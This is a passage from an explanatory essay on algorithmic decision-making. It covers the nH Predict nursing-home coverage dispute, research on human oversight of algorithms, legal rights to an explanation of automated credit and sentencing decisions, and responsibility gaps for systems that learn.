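A dispute over care for older Americans involves all of these pressures. Medicare is the US public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide its benefits. After leaving hospital, some patients need weeks of therapy in a nursing home, and their plan pays only while the stay meets Medicare's conditions. nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, estimates how long a stay will last. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, began using naviHealth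 for its Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and its parent company bought naviHealth in May 2020.

The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others, so its estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, not how long this patient needs to stay. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in the medical news outlet STAT on Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT* records that the tool estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and that her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. UnitedHealth's patients were therefore not the only ones the tool affected.

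STAT later reported that naviHealth had pressed its staff to keep to the estimates. According to STAT's account of the series in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the company set a target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and employees who did not comply risked dismissal. On an estimate of 17 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. The target applied to stays overall, so an employee could in theory have offset a long stay with a short one, but she would have needed a reason to take that risk for a particular patient.

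UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a different account, describing nH Predict as a planning aid. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the estimate to prepare for the patient's discharge and help choose a date for reviewing the stay. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician called a medical director. The coordinator cannot refuse payment. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and, the company says, does not rely on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

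Both accounts could be largely true. If the estimate helps to set the review date, it affects when a patient first risks losing payment. A coordinator under pressure to meet a target may refer a case she would otherwise have approved, and the physician might then refuse it without looking at the estimate. This could have happened even if physicians made every refusal, but no court has yet decided whether the evidence shows that it did.

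The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, examined how three insurers handled care after a hospital stay. A federal court later cited the report for its finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase suggests that the software may have contributed to refusals, but it does not show how much, because the company also changed its contractor, staff and procedures.

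The 90 per cent error rate that press and social media reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. The patients suing allege that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure is weak evidence about the other refusals. The article also cites federal investigators, who found that plans reversed 97 per cent of appealed refusals of nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed. Some of those patients may have supplied new records, but a physician's review whose refusals are reversed so often on appeal cannot have been a strong safeguard for them.

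### What the court has and has not decided

The lawsuit began in November 2023. Its lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped because of the algorithm, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he was in hospital with those injuries and that it did not cover his care after the refusal, but it denies any liability.

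In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws they relied on. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care, so the court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether each refusal was medically right.

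The parties then disputed what the company had to disclose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. It must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and of how its internal AI review board supervised the tool. It need not disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the tool, because Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to show how the company used the tool's estimates without finding out why it predicted a particular number of days.

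By September 2026 the case had not reached trial, and no court had certified it as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. In August the plaintiffs objected to a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has accepted. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), on 1 September Judge Elkins let the company amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October for their expert evidence.

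The newsletter also reports lawsuits against two other insurers. One is against Humana over the same tool. The other accuses Cigna of letting doctors refuse insurance claims in batches, at about one a second. If the accusation against Cigna is accurate, a doctor was formally in charge of each decision but had no time to make it.

### The case against relying on human oversight

In 2022, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, warned that governments were putting too much faith in human oversight of algorithms. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

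Green argues that people cannot do what policies requiring human oversight ask of them, citing research on automation bias and on the failure of explanations. He also argues that these policies make matters worse, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The public feels protected, and the people who chose the system escape scrutiny. Laux adds that people trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved, so ineffective oversight can lead them to trust it too much.

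There is evidence that oversight sometimes works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-abuse hotline see a score estimating a child's risk before they decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. The study covers only one workplace, but the decisions were real, unlike those in most of the experiments that Green's critics and supporters cite.

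Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that catching errors is only one of the jobs a person may do. She may also listen to the applicant, explain the decision, slow the process down or take the blame, and they argue that a law should specify which of these jobs it requires. On this view, the officer may be worth keeping because the carpenter can talk to her, even if she makes the bank's decisions no more accurate. But the bank could not then cite her as a check on the system's mistakes.

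Green proposes moving the burden from the official to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Agencies could still use human oversight if they met these conditions.

### Designs that give the overseer a chance

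Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) say an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the case, control over her own attention and conduct, and the right intentions. A naviHealth coordinator could approve more days of care, so she had some power. If STAT's reporting is right, an approval that helped a patient could endanger her job, so the target worked against her intentions in a way that more training would not have fixed.

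In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three versions of a design that makes people think before they see a system's advice. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who immediately received the advice with an explanation. The versions that helped most were also the least liked, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. A bank that tried this would have to keep the design despite its officers' complaints and give them enough time to use it.

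Overriding the system should also take the officer no more work than agreeing with it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI system's labels on images. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong labels. Many banks would be tempted to require a written justification for overrides but not for agreements, which would create the same incentive to agree.

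Another approach is to vary how much human checking each case gets. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the ordinary group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. This reduced the reading work by 44 per cent, and the radiologists found more cancers. Missed cancers eventually become visible, so researchers could also compare how many appeared between screenings. Results published in 2026 showed no more in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) than in the ordinary group (1.76).

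AI tools could also help supervise other AI systems. In the same podcast as Laux, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture argues that a firm running hundreds of systems will need such tools. Laux agrees that people cannot keep up with fast-moving agents unaided, but compares using AI to supervise AI to a hall of mirrors. The officer would then need to know when to trust the second system, and automation bias could affect her use of it too.

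A human overseer still has to use judgement when the threshold for objecting is numerical. Laux imagines a recruitment system whose developer requires the selection rate for women to be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system picks four out of ten men and three out of ten women, a ratio of 75 per cent. The overseer should object under the rule, but her supervisor may say that three and four are close enough. Someone has to decide in advance whether she can stop the process even if her supervisor disagrees.

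The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias by name. Technical standards for this were still missing when the EU postponed the requirement. *The National Law Review* (July 2026) reports that it will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Laux worries that organisations will treat the requirement as a checklist. An employer might give someone two pages on bias and errors, then tick a box to say that it has instructed her. He would test whether she can act on the instructions. A bank could do this by mixing old files with known outcomes into an officer's queue, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and recording which recommendations she overrides. It would have to keep those files away from real customers and run the test under her usual time pressure and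 targets.

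## Whether people affected by a decision are owed an explanation

A bank that tests its officers in this way may turn away fewer good borrowers, but it still has to answer the carpenter who wants to know why it refused her. A loan officer might not have been able to give her the true reason either, and philosophers disagree about whether that weakens her claim to an explanation. Her legal right to one depends on where she lives and how much of the decision the bank left to the system.

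### The charge of a double standard

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque systems ask more of machines than of people. They support a right to explanation, but they don't think a good explanation must describe a system's internal workings, since nobody asks a judge to describe her brain activity. A judge explains a sentence by saying what she believed about the offender and what she wanted the sentence to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and Zerilli and colleagues think its equivalent should be enough for a machine. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver that her night-time trips counted against her and her long experience counted in her favour, without describing the network that weighed them.

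They add that a stricter demand could do harm. In 2018 a House of Lords committee said that nobody should deploy a system that substantially affects a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Human officials have never met that standard, and if the only systems that can meet it are less accurate, requiring it will give people worse decisions.

People seem to apply different standards to humans and algorithms. In three experiments that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues reported in 2022, participants demanded less transparency from human decision-makers. Zerilli and colleagues think this difference rests on a mistake about how well people understand themselves.

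### What people know about their own choices

Much of the evidence comes from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

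In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", made a particular answer more likely, here the brand Tide. Across eight such questions, the related pairs raised the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could remember the pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that their mothers used Tide, or that they liked the box.

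People also named influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and removed a description of a baby's dirty crib from some copies. The description had no measurable effect on how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it had made the extract more moving. Students who had not read it predicted the same effect. The readers seem to have been applying a common belief about what moves people, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the way schools teach addition when researchers asked how it had added two numbers.

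Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often a loan officer misjudges her own reasons on an ordinary file. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) goes further and argues that the stocking study is no evidence against introspection. On this view, sceptics confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and only the process is a proper object of introspection. That may be a good defence of introspection, but it does not help the carpenter, because an officer who cannot detect what caused her decision cannot rule out that a postcode influenced it.

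In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent, and no more than 26 per cent by any measure. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Explanations for the swapped faces were as confident and detailed as those for the faces people had actually chosen. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

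Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), from the same laboratory, later tried it with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, using a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) describes a political version in Argentina. People were less confident about the altered answers even when they did not point out the change, which suggests that they had noticed something.

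*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger grounds for doubting that people are blind to the swaps. The researchers had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4 per cent of the swaps at once. The total rose to 92.1 per cent when the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including those they had not mentioned. Most people who never spoke up said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Another 23 participants, who chose between black-and-white faces, reported only 71.7 per cent of the swaps during or after the test.

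This supports trust in introspection but not in stated reasons. Of the ten people in the first experiment who reported nothing, eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. They apparently knew the choice was not theirs and defended it anyway because the situation seemed to require it. An officer who has to write the refusal letter for a decision the system made is in a similar position.

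### What a stated reason commits someone to

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides Zerilli and colleagues' reasoning into two steps: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second step. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque and both fall short of what they owe, and one may be easier to improve. For example, a bank can run an applicant's file through an AI system again with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, but it cannot make an officer forget the file and judge it afresh.

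The philosopher Uwe Peters disputes the first step. When people give a reason for what they did, they often adjust their later conduct to fit it. Suppose the officer tells the carpenter that she refuses applicants whose income varies by more than a third from year to year. Even if she made this up, her colleagues now expect her to treat the next such applicant the same way, and she will want to avoid looking inconsistent or dishonest, so the statement can become true of her later decisions. By contrast, a program that attaches explanations to a credit model's decisions does not change how the model decides.

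How much an officer's reason commits her in later cases depends on whether anyone remembers it. If she gives 2,000 applicants a reason each and no one compares them, she is under little pressure to be consistent. The bank could also make such a commitment for the system by announcing the one-third rule, testing whether the system follows it and overruling refusals that break it. The carpenter could then hold the bank to that rule, although the promise would come from the bank and not from the explanation program.

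Another reason to hold machines to a higher standard is that one system can repeat the same mistake across many cases. If one loan officer out of forty distrusts self-employed people, the carpenter may get a different officer when she reapplies. If the bank's system has learned the same bias, every branch will refuse her. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some human decisions, such as those of a supreme court, affect just as many people, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides. This answers the claim that machines need a special standard just because they are machines. But by the same rule, a bank that replaces forty officers with one system should meet a higher standard than any of the officers did, because each error in how the system decides has higher stakes.

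Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022. Their main example is Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. The aircraft's stabilizing software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the aircraft was climbing too steeply and acted sensibly on that belief. That explanation omits the design fault that let one broken sensor bring down an aircraft. Engineers can inspect and change a design in ways not yet possible with a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what machines do than for what other people do.

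They also doubt that the intentional stance applies to every network. If an image classifier relies on a quantity that people have no word for, saying that it "thought" the picture showed a dog because of the ears would be inventing a reason.

The first argument is convincing about what a regulator should see, but it helps the carpenter less. The aircraft software was a conventional program whose flaw can be explained in one sentence, whereas a description of a neural network's design would not tell her why she was refused. The second argument makes her position worse. If nobody can state the grounds for a network's decision in ordinary terms, the bank can't give her the kind of reason she asked for, and it could meet the standard only by using a different kind of system.

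### What the carpenter could do with a reason

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is a person's ability to represent her interests and values to those who decide about her and to adapt her conduct to their rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as a benefits agency. Opacity seriously threatens it, and Vredenburgh argues that a right to explanation would protect it without imposing too great a burden.

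She asks for a normative explanation of why the rules are reasonable and a causal explanation of how they produced this result. Before applying, the carpenter could use the rules to decide whether to pay off a debt or wait for another year of accounts. Afterwards, the carpenter could use the causal explanation to find a wrong figure in her file, and the normative one to argue that the bank should not count gaps between jobs against people in the building trade. She would not need to know a neural network's weights for any of this. Even a true explanation would not serve the interest if no one could act on it, but a short and partial one might.

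Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the reasons for wanting an explanation call for something that is difficult and perhaps impossible to get from automated systems. She recommends evaluating the outcomes of automated decisions instead. A regulator could then check whether a bank refuses creditworthy self-employed people more often than others, and order it to stop. This would protect many people who never complain, but it would not find an error in the carpenter's file, such as a tax bill that the bank entered twice, because one wrong file among thousands would not noticeably change the statistics.

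### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required explanations of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. In London's view, doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system has proved accurate in careful tests than about whether someone can explain it.

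He adds that plausible explanations can mislead, and a well-known American trial supports him. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them, reasoning that this would save lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took them had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

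London was writing about medicine, and his argument is weaker when applied to credit, partly because the evidence is usually poorer. Drug makers can test a drug on randomly chosen patients, but banks and courts seldom find out how the people they refused or jailed would have behaved.

Even excellent evidence that the credit system works would leave the carpenter with a complaint. A treatment that works is good for the patient, because she and her doctor both want her to get better. A credit system works if it makes money for the bank, and it could do that by using the carpenter's postcode as a stand-in for her race. Its accuracy therefore cannot show that it relied on acceptable grounds. The patient can also refuse lithium, or stop taking it if it makes her ill, but a defendant cannot decline the prediction that put him in jail.

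A bail decision also depends on information about the individual, which may be wrong. Suppose a defendant's record lists a missed hearing that was actually his cousin's. A system's good average performance is no answer to him, or to the claimants who wrongly lost their benefits. London's argument can justify a court's decision to adopt a tested system, but it does not settle what the court owes to someone who says the system was wrong about him. Some medical decisions are similar. When a hospital uses a score to decide which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed, the other patient's family may fairly ask why, because she was denied the bed, not given a treatment that works for unknown reasons.

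### The European right and two credit cases

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a part of the preamble that is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation.

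They also disagreed about the word "solely", which seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details. It disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but said the weights were a trade secret and that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

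The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing. If so, nobody would have had to explain the score to the applicant, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court gave that gap as a reason for its ruling. So if the carpenter's bank buys its scores and its officers nearly always follow them, she can demand an explanation from the company that produced hers.

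The second case, C-203/22, established what such a company must say. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Austrian authorities ordered the agency to give her meaningful information. The agency gave her so little that she went back to court to have the order enforced, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

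In February 2025 the Court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to say how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, as a counterfactual explanation does. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights. An Austrian rule that normally protected business secrets from such requests was incompatible with the regulation.

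The ruling is both demanding and lenient for a bank that does not know why its system refused someone. The bank cannot simply report that the network is inscrutable, because under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, complexity does not excuse a failure to inform people. But it can produce a counterfactual by rerunning the system, without learning why the network works as it does. The Court did not specify which of many true counterfactuals a company must give, so a bank could still pick the least embarrassing one. It is also doubtful whether telling an applicant that £4,000 less debt would have been enough describes the principles "actually applied". National courts will have to decide that case by case.

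Regulators have fined financial companies that did not adequately explain automated rejections. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after its system rejected a credit card application from a man with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank sent general remarks about its scoring that were unrelated to his case. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company €492,000 in 2025 over similar refusals. SCHUFA announced a new score, planned for early 2026, that consumers could calculate themselves by adding up points for 12 published criteria. This is the kind of readable model Rudin recommends, but SCHUFA adopted it only after years of pressure from courts and consumer groups.

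In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to lawfully automate its refusal of the carpenter. The safeguards would remain, including her right to contest the refusal. The proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026.

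### When a person made the final decision

Article 86 of the AI Act covers people whom Article 22 does not cover. It applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if an official made the final decision. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits and suitability for jobs. A person who believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already give her such a right.

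A bank can describe the system's role without understanding the system. It could tell the carpenter that an officer saw a high risk score, checked her accounts and decided to follow the score. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. If the officer's only reason was the score, a truthful explanation would consist of the score alone, and no court has yet decided whether that is meaningful.

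The start date is also unclear in practice. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. As proposed, they did this by delaying the chapter of the Act that defines "high-risk", but Article 86 is in a different chapter. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 cannot apply to any system before then.

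The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that came into force in February 2026. A company may now make most significant decisions automatically on any lawful basis, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so a company cannot avoid the rules by having an officer rubber-stamp every decision.

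If the British bank does not know why its system refused the carpenter, the most useful of these safeguards is human intervention. An officer could read her file, speak to her and decide again. The carpenter could dispute the officer's reasons for upholding or replacing the refusal, though they would not explain why the system refused her. This works only if the officer is allowed to disagree with the system and isn't under pressure to defend it.

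### American notices of reasons

American lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before they used machine learning. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and soon extended it to require reasons. Under the Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days and either state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The rules also cover small businesses, so an American carpenter borrowing for a van could use them.

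The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives must be the factors it actually considered, but the lender need not explain how they counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. For a low score, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reporting the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The lender may instead use the average for all applicants, although the two methods can produce different reasons.

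In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rules, stated that they have no exception for complex algorithms. A lender that cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal cannot lawfully use the system to refuse credit. This is the clearest rule in any of these laws for decisions that nobody can explain. In practice, lenders use feature attribution to fill in the notices, but different attribution methods often disagree, so a notice can look complete and still be wrong about what led to the refusal.

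The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025 and has since sharply reduced its enforcement. The duty to give reasons comes from the statute and the regulation rather than the guidance, and both still required lenders to give notice of their reasons in 2026. The changes the Bureau proposed to Regulation B in November 2025 concerned discrimination and special lending programmes. An American carpenter therefore keeps her right to the reasons and can sue a lender that withholds them, but a federal regulator is less likely to enforce that right for her.

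### Secret scores and due process

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, which usually includes a fair chance to answer the case against her. Two courts considered within a year of each other whether a secret score could be part of that process, and they reached different conclusions.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing, the court received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The program rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. The program's maker treated the weights as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could see how his answers had led to the scores.

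In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that he could check the accuracy of the answers and public records that went into the program, and that the judge had other reasons for the same sentence. The court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that include the scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that studies have questioned whether they are fair to minority defendants. A judge who has read that warning still does not know whether a particular score is wrong. Psychologists' evidence about anchoring, the tendency of a number to influence later judgements, suggests that she may also find the score hard to ignore.

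The teachers in Houston did better. Their school district rated them partly with software from the SAS Institute, which compared their pupils' test results with the results it predicted. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the method secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access he received. The district admitted that errors in the data or code could make a score wrong, but it would not promptly correct one teacher's score, because that meant rerunning the whole analysis and might change everyone else's.

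In May 2017 a federal judge held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including the argument that the method was irrational. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He suggested that if the district wanted to keep using a secret method, the proper remedy might be to stop it from dismissing people on that basis. The case settled that October before reaching trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores if they could not verify them.

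The courts considered different uses of a score. The judge in Loomis said he would have imposed the same sentence without it, while a Houston teacher could lose her job because of it. This difference gives officials a reason to describe every score as only one factor among several, and a court that accepts that description without checking how often officials depart from the score will miss cases like SCHUFA's. In the Loomis and Houston disputes, the method was secret but someone at each company could have explained it, whereas there may be no one who can explain a neural network's score. The Wisconsin court's approach would still allow a judge to use such a score if she could support the sentence on other grounds. Under the Houston ruling, a teacher's expert would need to be able to rerun the network on corrected data and confirm the score, which is possible even if no one can say why the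 network produced it.

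## Who is responsible when nobody could foresee the decision

A court can grant the carpenter an explanation without deciding whether anyone did wrong. If the refusal was a mistake and made her lose a contract, she may also want someone to blame. People usually blame a person who knew, or should have known, what might happen, but neither the engineers nor the manager who bought the system expected it to refuse her.

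Whether that excuses them depends on what they did beforehand. In the first case, the untested system, the bank lends to many self-employed people but never tested the system on them. In the second, the invoicing case, the bank tested the system on thousands of files from every trade and found nothing wrong. A month after launch, a popular invoicing app changes the wording on its users' payments, and the network happens to treat the new wording like gambling winnings. It refuses the carpenter and 60 other good borrowers before anyone notices. Careful testing would not have found this, because the wording did not exist yet.

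### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
2. The makers and users of machines that learn cannot predict or control some of what those machines do.
3. Nobody therefore deserves blame for those outcomes.

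The manual for an ordinary machine tells the operator what to expect. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. No manual can tell the operator what to expect from a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that learns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lift also has to make some mistakes to learn.

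Matthias argues that knowing how often a manufacturer's lifts go wrong does not establish who is responsible for the executive's wait, because a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" guarantees nothing about a particular ride. Society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

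The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, like the lift. The bank's engineers, by contrast, stopped adjusting the weights before launch, so they could test the same system that later refused the carpenter. Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. If the bank knows that its system wrongly refuses one good self-employed applicant in 50, it knows that it will wrongly refuse more of them, even if it cannot say which ones. Similarly, a factory that poisons a river is not excused because it cannot name the people who will fall ill. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings.

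The bank is therefore to blame for the untested system, because it could have found out how the system treated self-employed people. The invoicing case is harder for Matthias's critics, because there the bank did try to find out.

### Many hands and four gaps

Blame can also disappear when many people contribute to a harm but none of them contributes or knows enough to deserve blame for all of it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. For example, a data broker might supply the bank's vendor with some faulty records. The vendor trains the model on them, a bank manager sets the cut-off, a compliance officer approves the system after reading a summary, and a loan officer sends the refusal. Each may have made only a small, forgivable mistake. The same can happen without machine learning, in a bureaucracy that works on paper.

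Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps. They distinguish four, which could all occur in lending:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody at the bank could individually have foreseen or prevented the refusal |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The officer cannot tell the carpenter why she is refusing her |
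| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their actions to a public forum | A state-owned bank cannot tell parliament how a contractor's system chooses borrowers |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Each engineer assumes that someone else is checking how the system treats self-employed people |

A readable model might help the officer explain the refusal, but it would not make the engineers check anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against "solutionism", the hope that one technical or legal tool will close every gap. They also point out that the gaps affect one another. If designers and managers can often legitimately escape blame, they have less reason to prevent harm.

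Leaving the system untested was a failure of active responsibility, which is itself grounds for blame. In the invoicing case, the staff took their duties seriously, and there may be no one to blame.

### Deployment as the culpable act

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame her anyway because she chose to drink before driving. Similarly, someone who deploys an unpredictable system might be to blame for whatever it does, even if she could not foresee the particular harm.

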